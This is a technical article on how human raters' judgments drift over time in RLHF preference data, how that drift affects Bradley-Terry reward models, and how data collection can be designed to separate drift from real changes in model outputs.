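# Modeling rater bias that changes over time when training reward models

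## Reward models, raters and the kinds of bias that can change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and developers still use it as one part of turning a language model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people to judge its outputs and use those judgments to train a reward model, which scores any output with a single number. Finally, they train the language model further so that its outputs score higher. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. Here, "rater" means anyone who judges its outputs, including people the literature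 calls annotators, labelers, evaluators or trainers.

Reward models are used because human judgments are expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much to pay people to judge. They instead had contractors judge several hundred to several thousand pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, then used a model fitted to those judgments to score everything else.

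A small set of judgments therefore has a lot of influence. Raters tire, learn the task, and change their minds about what matters, so a judgment from the last week may not mean the same as one from the first, but the method treats them as equivalent. Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater, or a whole group of raters, judges the same material. Its effect on a reward model depends on what has changed.

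### How comparisons become scores

The most common kind of reward model learns from comparisons: a rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues found this easier for people, in some domains, than giving an absolute score. To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each output a positive strength and sets the chance that a rater prefers A to B at A's share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is exp(r), where r is a score that can take any value, the formula becomes

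P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Chess players will know the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

Training then looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices probable. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

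loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards each other by a larger step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this process, repeated over the whole dataset, as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences matter, adding 10 to every score changes no probability and no loss, so the overall level of the scores is arbitrary.

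The formula has no term for the date or the rater. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) call this the assumption of a stable target. Under this assumption, there is one fixed probability that the first of any two outputs is preferred, and disagreement is noise around it, so more labels bring the estimate closer to the true value. They contrast this with a model in which the scores depend on the rater's state at the time, such as stress or attention. A single reward model trained on data from many states fits the average of the preferences across them.

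Whether that is harmful depends on the pattern. If the effects of raters' states are independent of one another and centred on the stable preference, they act as extra noise, and a larger dataset reduces their influence. But if one state prevails for months and pushes judgments in one direction, averaging over more of those judgments won't remove the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis and plan how to test it, but they did not measure such a shift. The reasoning still applies to any lasting change in judgment, whatever its cause.

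### Four things that can change

A severity offset is a constant amount by which a rater scores everything higher or lower than other raters do. A standard remedy for score data is the many-facet Rasch model, which subtracts a severity term for each rater before comparing the things rated. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) presents this model alongside a Bradley-Terry model for comparisons, but only the model for scores includes severity.

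Comparisons seem to help with uneven use of a scale more generally. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by marking them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for marks. Constant offsets cannot explain that gap, because adding a constant to all of one expert's marks doesn't change that expert's ranking. A more likely explanation is that the scale has only five points and each expert spreads the paintings across them differently.

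A position preference is a tendency to favour whichever output the rater sees first, or second. In people it seems to be small. The human annotators behind *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset of comparisons, favoured the second response by 5.1%. Some of that may be a recency effect, and some may reflect a real difference in quality, since stronger models could have produced more of the second responses. Katoch and colleagues found a similar problem in data from AI judges. One model, claude-v1, had appeared second far more often than first, so a preference for the second position would have looked like a difference in quality.

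Consistency is how reliably a rater picks the output that the rater's own scores rank higher. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) models it as a slope β on the score difference, so that the chance of preferring A to B is σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). With β at 1, a rater picks an output with a one-point lead 73% of the time. With β at 0.5, as might happen when the rater is tired, that falls to 62%. Developers usually treat β as one constant for all raters, and the standard Bradley-Terry model sets it to 1. They do this because doubling every score and halving β gives the same probabilities, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), nobody can estimate β without some reference rewards to calibrate against. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. They argued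 that people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one output is far better, whereas with a slope alone the errors vanish as the score gap grows.

Criteria drift here means a change in the weight that raters give to some feature of the outputs, such as length. The term comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a small study in which nine people used a new tool to grade a language model's outputs. Grading led participants to change their criteria. Some wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two participants first failed any output that listed an entity that was not a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. The study's notion of drift is broader than a change in weight, but such drift can enter a reward model's formula as a changed weight.

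To see which of these matter for comparisons, write a rater's opinion of an output as its quality r, plus a weight w times its length ℓ, plus a severity offset s. Let b be the rater's lean towards the output shown first, and let that be A. The log-odds of choosing A (the number that goes into σ) are then

β[(r(A) + wℓ(A) + s) − (r(B) + wℓ(B) + s)] + b = β[r(A) − r(B) + w(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))] + b.

The offset s cancels, but the slope β, the weight w and the lean b remain. These three can change independently. For example, a rater may be highly consistent and still lean towards the first output. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses a similar equation for panels of AI judges, with one slope per judge, a separate lean towards the candidate labelled A, and further terms for the effects of swapping the display order.

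A team that trains on comparisons can therefore ignore a rater's growing strictness if it affects all outputs equally. The offset cancels only if it is the same for both outputs, which is a safe assumption when one rater judges them side by side. The assumption fails when a team collects scores first and builds the comparisons later. If A got its score in week 3 and B in week 15, the difference in strictness between those weeks stays in the data and looks like a difference in quality. Strictness that grows only for long answers doesn't cancel either, because it is a change in w.

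### Three clocks

Rater bias can change with the rater's experience, the calendar date or the version of the policy. Learning and fatigue depend on experience, counted in judgments made or hours worked. Changes tied to the date, such as new instructions, reach all raters in the same week, however experienced they are. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a case from Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where the questions put to annotators changed during development as new features and failures appeared. The policy version matters because raters judge what the current system produces. *Who Validates the Validators?* found that their criteria adapt to that output, so any change to the model can cause criteria drift.

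In practice, raters, models and prompts tend to change at the same time. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Over that period, new annotators joined, existing ones grew more familiar with the work, and better versions of the model supplied the outputs. The average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens (word fragments). Annotators also rated more and more pairs as nearly equal, which Meta attributed to the improving model. That is plausible, but raters becoming less consistent could have produced a similar pattern, and separating the two explanations requires data collected for that purpose. Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), went through six rounds of training with new annotations in each, and Meta made the prompts harder as the model improved.

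Calendar time is the easiest measure of time for outsiders to obtain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps, but rater identities are less reliable and records of workload or breaks are usually missing.

### Which preference to recover

When raters' preferences change over time, a developer has to specify which preference the reward model should recover. This target preference can take three forms.

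The latest preference is the standard raters applied at the end of data collection. A time average is the mean of the standards they applied over the whole period. A stable preference is a standard set by something other than the drifting judgments, such as a written rule or the verdicts of an independent panel.

The time average depends on what it averages over. Pooling all the data gives every comparison equal weight, which gives every week equal weight only if the batches are the same size. The first batch for *Llama 2* had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, so a pooled average is much closer to the late standard than to the early one. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. So one project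 can lean towards different targets at different stages.

### An example with length

An invented example illustrates the differences. A team collects 21 weekly batches, numbered 0 to 20, of 100 comparisons each, 2,100 in total. The two outputs in each pair are nearly equal in quality, so r(A) − r(B) is close to zero, and length is the only feature that affects the raters' choices. Length is scaled so that differences within pairs have a variance of 1, which makes a gap of one unit typical. Raters are equally consistent throughout (β = 1) and have no position preference.

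The weight on length, w, starts at 0 in week 0 and rises by 0.02 a week, so w = 0.02t in week t and reaches 0.40 in week 20. For a pair whose lengths differ by one unit, raters choose the longer output 50% of the time at the start and σ(0.40), or about 60%, at the end. For a difference of two units, the final figure is 69%. The change is slow enough to miss because, at one unit, it is only about half a percentage point a week, while chance alone would move the result of 100 such comparisons by around five points.

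Length is a realistic choice of feature. Nie and colleagues filtered their pairs by difference in length because, in their view, length may go along with quality but should not be what mainly drives preferences. The example goes further and stipulates that the stable weight on length is exactly 0. The three targets then come apart:

| Target preference | Weight on length | Longer output chosen, at one unit of difference |
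|---|---|---|
| Latest (week 20) | 0.40 | 60% |
| Time average (weeks 0 to 20) | 0.20 | 55% |
| Stable (stipulated) | 0 | 50% |

An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, fitted to all 2,100 comparisons as if they came from one fixed preference, would estimate a weight near 0.20, which was the raters' actual standard only in week 10. The stable weight of 0 happens to match their standard in week 0, but nobody could tell from the comparisons that the first week deserves more trust than the last. The stable weight is stipulated here, and in a real project it would have to come from a source other than the drifting judgments.

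## How much raters' judgments change over time

People who judge the same pair twice within a few days often change their answer, and on close calls they may do so about a third of the time. Much of this looks like random inconsistency. Lasting change is harder to measure, and the best evidence for it comes from exam scoring, classroom observation and experiments on moral choices. There is little direct evidence about raters of language-model outputs, because the studies that repeat items are small and cover only days.

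### Telling inconsistency from drift

Suppose a rater picks A over B with probability p whenever the pair comes up, and each answer is independent of the last. Two answers then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and 32% when p is 0.8, even though the rater's standards never change. Such reversals are as common after a month as after a day, and equally common in both directions. They do little harm to a reward model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may simply have a weak preference for A, and a Bradley-Terry model can represent such a preference.

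Drift changes p itself. If p moves from p₀ to p₁, the share of pairs that switch from A to B, minus the share that switch from B to A, is

p₀(1 − p₁) − (1 − p₀)p₁ = p₀ − p₁.

In the earlier example with length, the chance of choosing the longer output rose from 50% to 60% for a typical pair. If raters judged such pairs in both the first and the last week, 30% of their answers would switch to the longer output and 20% to the shorter one. The total would also be 50% if the chance had stayed at 50%, so the overall rate of changed answers cannot show whether raters drifted. Drift can be detected from the direction of the changes, or from a rise in disagreement as the time between judgments grows.

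Individual raters can drift without changing the pooled data much. If some come to favour longer answers and others shorter ones, their drifts largely cancel, but a shift that most raters share still shows up.

### Repeated choices over several days

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on repeated comparisons. Members of the public chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, life years gained and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session. The order of the features and the side each patient appeared on were random, which made the repeats harder to recognise. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions,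 which were about 45 hours apart on average.

About 6 to 20% of participants' answers to the repeated pairs differed from the answer the participant gave most often to that pair. This measure understates inconsistency when there are few repeats. If a participant saw a pair six to ten times and chose by coin toss, only about 34 to 38% of their answers would differ from their most frequent one, on average, rather than 50%.

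Difficulty explains part of the variation. Answers were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They were less consistent when the features were evenly split, which is roughly what a Bradley-Terry model predicts for options with similar scores. Participants who weighed more features were also less consistent, as were those who took longer to answer.

To look for drift, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each participant's answers in each session. They measured how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models fitted to only 60 answers are imprecise, so two of them would disagree somewhat even if the person's judgments had not changed. But that imprecision does not depend on the time between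 sessions, so the downward trend is better evidence of drift than the disagreement is.

The researchers also split participants at the median by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and by how well their session models agreed.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 |
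| Unstable | Unstable | 153 |

The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models come closest to pure random inconsistency, because they kept weighing many features in much the same way and still gave different answers. Both groups with stable answers came to rely on fewer features over time. Fatigue could explain this, but so could people working out what they really think, and whether a reward model should follow the change depends on which explanation is right. In the group with unstable answers and unstable models, the importance of individual features shifted a great deal. The study reports a correlation of 0.74 between this shift and the session number, but this is much less informative than the size of the shift, because the measure adds up changes from one session to the next and so can only rise.

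Instability made people harder to predict. A neural-network version of the Bradley-Terry model, trained separately on each participant, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Random inconsistency would produce some gap, but it would not make errors increase with the number of questions since training, as they did for the unstable group. This trend was significant for models trained on sessions 1, 3 and 4, and narrowly missed significance for session 2 (p = 0.06).

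These results suggest a lot of inconsistency and, in some people, a modest drift within about a week. They do not show how quickly raters of language-model outputs drift, because the participants were not trained raters, had no scoring guidelines, and faced moral dilemmas that many had probably never considered.

### Repeat judgments of language-model outputs

The closest equivalent for text is a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on their personal details. Participants compared two responses to queries from their own ChatGPT history. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 pairs (68%).

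That is close to the result for the harder kidney scenarios. If everyone departed from their usual answer 20% of the time, two answers would agree 68% of the time. The match is only rough, partly because raters of the text could also answer "about the same", and a tie on the second occasion did not count as agreement. With 75 judgments, the margin of error is at least 10 points either way.

Raters seemed more consistent when their first preference was strong. Those who had first called one response "much better" picked it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), against 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgments, which reduces noise but would not remove drift, because a rater who has come to strongly prefer long answers may call them "much better".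 The study's 32% disagreement could also include some drift, since the study does not break down the changes by direction.

Raters may be more consistent on other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order, and their ratings were highly stable. But similarity is a narrower question than preference, and a rater can be sure that two answers differ without being sure which is better.

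Large public datasets rarely allow this kind of test. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two of them, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found inconsistency by comparing ratings of similar prompts. They say that testing consistency over time requires repeating items across sessions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that research on annotator bias has mostly studied fairly stable characteristics of annotators rather than changes within one person.

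A dataset can also drift when its mix of annotators changes, even if no individual's judgments do. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators were therefore not only less reliable but also tended to give different verdicts and ratings from the rest, so hiring more of them in one month than another can shift a project's average judgment.

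### Change in a single rater

Some raters change within an hour or so of work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tracks accuracy in CIFAR-10H, a public dataset in which each annotator labelled 200 small images in sequence. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 annotators' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of the session to the second. An annotator who was 95% accurate throughout would show such a drop by chance in fewer than one in a thousand sessions, though chance drops of this size are more likely for less accurate annotators.

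One annotator improved over the first images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then got worse and partly recovered. Accuracy therefore does not always decline steadily, and a straight line fitted to this record would miss both the early improvement and the recovery. The researchers chose this case for its distinct pattern, so it does not show what is typical. The loss of accuracy is also easy to see because images have correct labels, whereas with preferences the same lapse might look like a change of taste.

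The judgments of trained exam raters can also change over time. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English Literature. Using a version of the many-facet Rasch model, they found that some raters became significantly more or less accurate as scoring went on, while others began to use the rating scale differently. A change in how a rater uses the scale can leave their average score unchanged. For example, a rater who stops giving very high and very low marks may be no stricter overall but separates good essays from bad ones less clearly.

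A rater's judgments can also shift from one day to the next. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, and "annoying" was one of the labels. Each annotator's items included 80 hidden repeats. The first annotator gave the same label again on 61 of them, and the second on 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which is what random inconsistency looks like. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day, but was flat within each batch.

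That jump barely showed in the second annotator's repeats, where two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed away from it. Even if all 80 repeats had spanned the two batches, a rise of 4.4 points would have produced only three or four more changes to "annoying" than away from it. A few dozen repeats can therefore give a fair idea of a rater's consistency and still miss a drift that nearly doubles the use of a label.

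### Change shared by a group

Classroom observation offers one of the longest records of changes in raters' judgments. In *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (2015), Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey studied scores for 458 middle-school teachers over two years, and estimated changes in teaching separately from changes in the raters. Teaching changed little, but the raters' severity drifted a great deal in their first days of observation and kept drifting for nearly two years. The differences between raters also grew, so experience alone does not reliably make their judgments consistent. A team that discards each rater's first week may avoid the fastest drift but would still have to deal with the slower drift that follows.

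Exam scorers can check for such shifts with benchmark essays. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, had a panel of experienced readers agree on scores for the benchmarks, then mixed copies into the ordinary work. Most essays received only one rating, so without the benchmarks a run of low scores could have meant either a strict reader or weak essays.

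Raters' judgments can drift with little effect on final results. Measurement Incorporated, a test-scoring company, summarises a study by three of its researchers, Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019), of a multi-state American assessment from 2016 to 2018. The researchers compared raters' scores with expert scores for the same responses. Mathematics scoring was relatively stable. Raters became slightly stricter on short answers in English, and on essays they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on a student's result was less than one point, on scales that were 432 to 582 points wide.

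Changes in raters' judgments may affect reward models more than student scores. A student's score combines many items, so leniency on one trait can offset strictness on another. Students also can't rewrite an essay thousands of times to exploit a rater's new taste, but training a policy against a reward model does something close to that. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that optimisation can amplify flaws in a learned reward. For instance, a small shared drift towards preferring longer answers rewards the policy for lengthening all of them.

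### Feedback that depends on the learner

Raters can also respond to the system's progress. Researchers had noticed this possibility before language models became the main use of human feedback, because people training simple agents tended to give less feedback as training went on, though fatigue could also have caused the decline. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two explanations.

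In one study, online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For the first two rounds, the bad dog walked through the green squares, the alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and the good dog took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

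The first step of that third round was the same for everyone, but the average feedback was 9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. All had reached the same point in the task, so fatigue cannot explain the difference. They were judging the step partly against what they expected from that dog.

MacGlashan and colleagues modelled this with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

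A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected future reward from the learner's usual behaviour. The advantage is positive for an improvement and negative for a step backwards. This matches the trainers' feedback imperfectly. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of about zero, yet trainers gave the unchanged "alright" dog clearly negative feedback, so they seem to have punished a lack of progress as well as steps backwards.

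The lesson applies most directly to absolute scores. Someone who rates chatbot answers from 1 to 5 may give a 3 to an answer they would have given a 5 when the chatbot was worse. Pref-GUIDE (2025), a method for learning from live feedback, was a response to similar inconsistency in scores. Side-by-side comparisons cancel out a general rise in expectations, but they do not help when better models lead raters to care about different things, such as tone instead of factual errors.

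### Why reward models struggle with new batches

Production data from Meta looks at first like strong evidence of drift. Nie and colleagues trained a series of reward models for Meta's chat characters between September and December 2024, each on all the preference data collected so far. They tested every model on four batches, including batches collected after its training data ended. These are the accuracies on static data, where annotators judged the final responses in existing conversations:

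| Training data up to | 23 Sept. batch | 18 Oct. batch | 18 Nov. batch | 29 Dec. batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model was right more than 70% of the time on batches it had trained on, but only 55 to 62% of the time on later ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was lower on interactive data, where annotators chatted with the character themselves. The September model scored 60.8% on its own interactive batch and between 50.0% and 51.3% on the next three.

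These falls could come from a change in the raters or in what they rated. Meta kept deploying new models and collecting new conversations, and it added image generation after the public launch in July 2024. A reward model trained on September's responses had little chance to learn which December responses people would like, even if the raters' standards stayed the same.

The September model's accuracy fell by about 15 points on the next batch and then stayed level. This also fits poorly with slow, steady drift in raters' standards, which should have lowered accuracy further with each batch. It looks more like each batch had its own peculiarities, whether in its prompts, responses or raters.

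Harder pairs could have lowered accuracy as well. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. One reward model, trained on a randomly chosen label per pair, matched 60.2% of test labels chosen the same way, but 71.0% of the labels on which all three annotators agreed. The gap of nearly 11 points reflects noisy labels and close calls, with no change in standards over time. Accuracy will therefore fall if a later batch contains more close calls, even if raters' standards stay the same.

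Results on the old batches give some evidence against a large change in raters' judgments. The December model scored 74.2% on September's static data, slightly better than the September model. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines largely consistent. If raters had reversed their preferences between similar responses, a single reward model would have been hard to fit to both months. But good accuracy on old data doesn't prove that the standard stayed the same, because a large reward model may apply September's standard to September's responses based on their style, even without dates.

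Meta sometimes changed the annotation guidelines deliberately. When version 12 of the chat model began to overuse emojis, it adjusted both the guidelines and the mix of training data for the next three versions. It may be hard to tell from the resulting judgments whether raters were following new guidelines or their tastes had changed on their own. Meta could have tested the raters directly by having December's annotators judge September's pairs again.

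## Collecting data that can separate rater drift from real change

If outputs improve while raters become stricter, scores can stay exactly the same. More data of the same kind would not distinguish this from no change at all, so a team that wants to measure rater drift has to plan for it before collecting judgments. Ordinary preference data leave several important quantities unidentifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine their values.

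Suppose raters score outputs from 1 to 5, and each policy version appears in only one weekly batch. A version's average score is its quality plus an offset for how strict or lenient the raters were that week. If version 1 averages 3.6 in week 1 and version 2 averages 3.6 in week 2, the policy may not have improved, or it may have improved by 0.4 points while the raters became 0.4 points stricter. The model fits the data equally well if we add any constant to version 2's quality and subtract it from that week's offset.

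Comparisons cancel the offset but leave a similar gap. Let q be an output's quality apart from length, ℓ its length, v the weight that length deserves in the reward, and d the length bias of the raters in batch t. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then

q(A) − q(B) + (v + d(t)) × (ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)).

Only the sum v + d(t) affects the choices. Adding a constant to v and subtracting it from every batch's bias leaves the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data, unchanged. In the earlier example with length, the sum rose from 0 to 0.40, which fits all of these accounts:

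| Weight length deserves | Bias in week 0 | Bias in week 20 | Target this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.40 | Stable |
| 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 | Time average |
| 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | Latest |

The data show that the bias rose by 0.40 but not what its initial value was. An analyst who sets the first batch's bias to zero is choosing the first row by convention, without evidence for it.

Even the rise of 0.40 depends on the assumption that one reward function applies to every batch. If no output appears in two batches and the reward can take any form, length could raise the reward more for version 2's outputs than for version 1's. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) therefore defines identifiability relative to the comparison graph, the network formed by linking items that people compared. If no chain of comparisons connects the two versions' outputs, adding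 ten points to all of version 2's scores does not change the model's predictions for any comparison people made. Reward models get around this through the assumption that similar outputs deserve similar scores in any week, which can be false.

### When new outputs look like new raters

A reward model is misspecified if its formula cannot represent how people judge. A change in the outputs may then appear in the fitted model as a change in the raters.

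For example, suppose raters apply a fixed standard in which the value of an answer rises with twice the natural logarithm of its length in tokens, so each extra token adds less than the one before. When answers average 159 tokens, as in Llama 2's first batch, these raters choose an answer of 184 tokens over one of 134 about 65% of the time. When answers average 259 tokens, as in its last batch, they choose 284 tokens over 234 only about 60% of the time, although the gap is still 50 tokens. A model that values every extra token equally and fits a separate length bias to each batch would estimate a weaker bias in the last batch, even though the change came from the policy writing longer answers.

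A missing feature can cause the same error. An early policy might pad its long answers, while a later one fills them with useful detail. Raters who care only about the detail will choose long answers more often in the later batches. If the reward model measures length well and usefulness badly, it will attribute this change to a growing rater bias toward length, and more data will only make the wrong estimate more precise.

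### Llama 2's weekly batches

Many things changed at once while Meta collected data for *Llama 2*. Annotators wrote their own prompts, then chose between two responses from different variants of the model. The chat model went through five successive versions, and Meta collected new comparisons on the latest ones before each round of tuning. It did this because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on outputs unlike those it was trained on, but it also tied the policy version closely to the date.

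Comparing two variants in the same week shows which one raters preferred that week. These comparisons link one week to another only if later batches still include an older variant, and Meta prioritized the newest variants.

To check whether the prompts had changed, Meta sampled responses to each batch's prompts and scored them with a reward model. The best and median scores both fell over time, which suggested that the prompts were getting harder. This check does not depend on each week's raters, but a reward model might also give lower scores to responses when the prompts are merely unfamiliar. Meta also set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing but, as with its chat characters, it would not be able to tell what caused a change in accuracy between batches.

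### Log the rater, time, position and policy version

Separating rater drift from real change requires recording, for each judgment, a rater code, the time, each output's position on the screen, and the policy version that produced each output. If the display order is random, an analyst can use these records to estimate position preferences and follow individual raters. Keeping the records takes little effort, but rater codes raise privacy concerns and are useless if a vendor reassigns them or workers share accounts.

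Where records of working conditions are missing, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest estimating session lengths and breaks from timestamps, and exposure to distressing material from the share of sensitive prompts in a rater's recent work. But records cannot separate causes that always change together. For example, if week 2 contains only version 2, even a perfect log cannot separate the effect of the week from the effect of the version.

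Without rater codes, even large differences between raters can cancel out in the data. Suppose half the raters give length a weight of +1 and the other half a weight of −1. For two outputs one unit apart, the first group chooses the longer one 73% of the time and the second group 27%, so the pooled figure is 50%. It is 50% for every other pair too, because the two groups' probabilities always add up to 1. With one comparison per rater, the data look the same as if no rater cared about length.

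Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this construction to prove that such data cannot reveal the distribution of preferences, even with infinitely many raters. Their analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. (The survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, credits this paper to "Qin et al." by mistake.)

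A panel of generally indifferent raters could therefore split into two opposed groups without changing the pooled choices. The pooled choices can also change when no rater has changed their mind. If the mix of the two groups moved from 50:50 to 60:40, the pooled share choosing the longer output would rise from 50% to 55%.

Even two judgments from the same person help distinguish a divided panel from an indifferent one. In the divided panel, a rater's choices on two pairs with a one-unit gap go the same way, both longer or both shorter, 61% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent raters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of estimators, which covers most practical learning methods, cannot use anonymous data to consistently estimate how much preferences vary between people. The paper gets around this by using pairs of judgments from the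 same person. Recovering each rater's full set of weights takes far more data, because the number of varied comparisons per rater has to grow with the number of weights.

Another solution, proposed by Chidambaram and colleagues, is to offer raters three outputs instead of two. If the outputs' lengths are −1, 0 and 1, indifferent raters choose the middle one a third of the time, but both camps choose it only 24% of the time, so the pooled data now differ. In theory, one such choice per rater is enough if the outputs vary enough and are assigned independently of raters' preferences. In a simulation with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, three-way choices gave 58% accuracy for each of the opposites, compared with 52% and 55% for two-way choices. Models trained with known personality labels reached 76% and 77%, far above what the third option achieved without them.

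The impossibility result is a worst case. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies groups of two types under a weaker standard, which allows recovery to fail for a negligible set of parameter values. Less symmetrical groups may leave some trace in pooled comparisons. But real raters do not come in a known number of types. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also points out that disagreement can come from lasting differences between people, from forcing them to choose between outputs they consider equal, or from both. An "about the same" option would help distinguish these causes.

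### Link raters through shared items

Raters who never judge the same material are hard to compare, but a little overlap can be enough to connect them. Thomas Eckes gives an example in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a Council of Europe guide for language examiners. Four raters and ten candidates make 40 possible pairings, and one of Eckes's designs uses only 13. Nine candidates have one rater each, and all four raters score the tenth, which links all the raters and candidates.

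Another of Eckes's designs has more scores, but none that connect raters 1 and 2 with raters 3 and 4. If rater 1 gives lower scores than rater 3, rater 1 may be stricter or may have had weaker candidates. In a real writing exam with 18 raters, one rater scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Without those scores, the raters would have split into three unconnected groups.

When raters drift, the same person may judge like two different people in two different months. Eckes mentions that a problem rater who has had corrective training can be entered in the analysis as two raters, one before the training and one after. The links then have to run between periods as well as between people, or nothing will tie together the rater and batch terms fitted later.

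Shared judgments duplicate work, since each one could have gone to a new pair. A connected design can also be imprecise. If only one item links two groups, random error on that item affects every comparison between them, and if only one rater links them, that rater's drift does the same. When raters compare outputs, the shared pairs should also differ in the features suspected of causing bias, because a choice between two outputs of equal length doesn't show whether the rater prefers longer ones.

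### Mix old and new outputs in each session

Mixing old outputs into later rating batches helps separate the effect of the policy version from the effect of the week. In the earlier example with scores, suppose raters in week 2 also judge some of version 1's outputs and give them 3.2 on average, down from 3.6 in week 1. That suggests the raters have become 0.4 points stricter. Version 2 got 3.6 from the same raters in the same week, so it is 0.4 points better than version 1.

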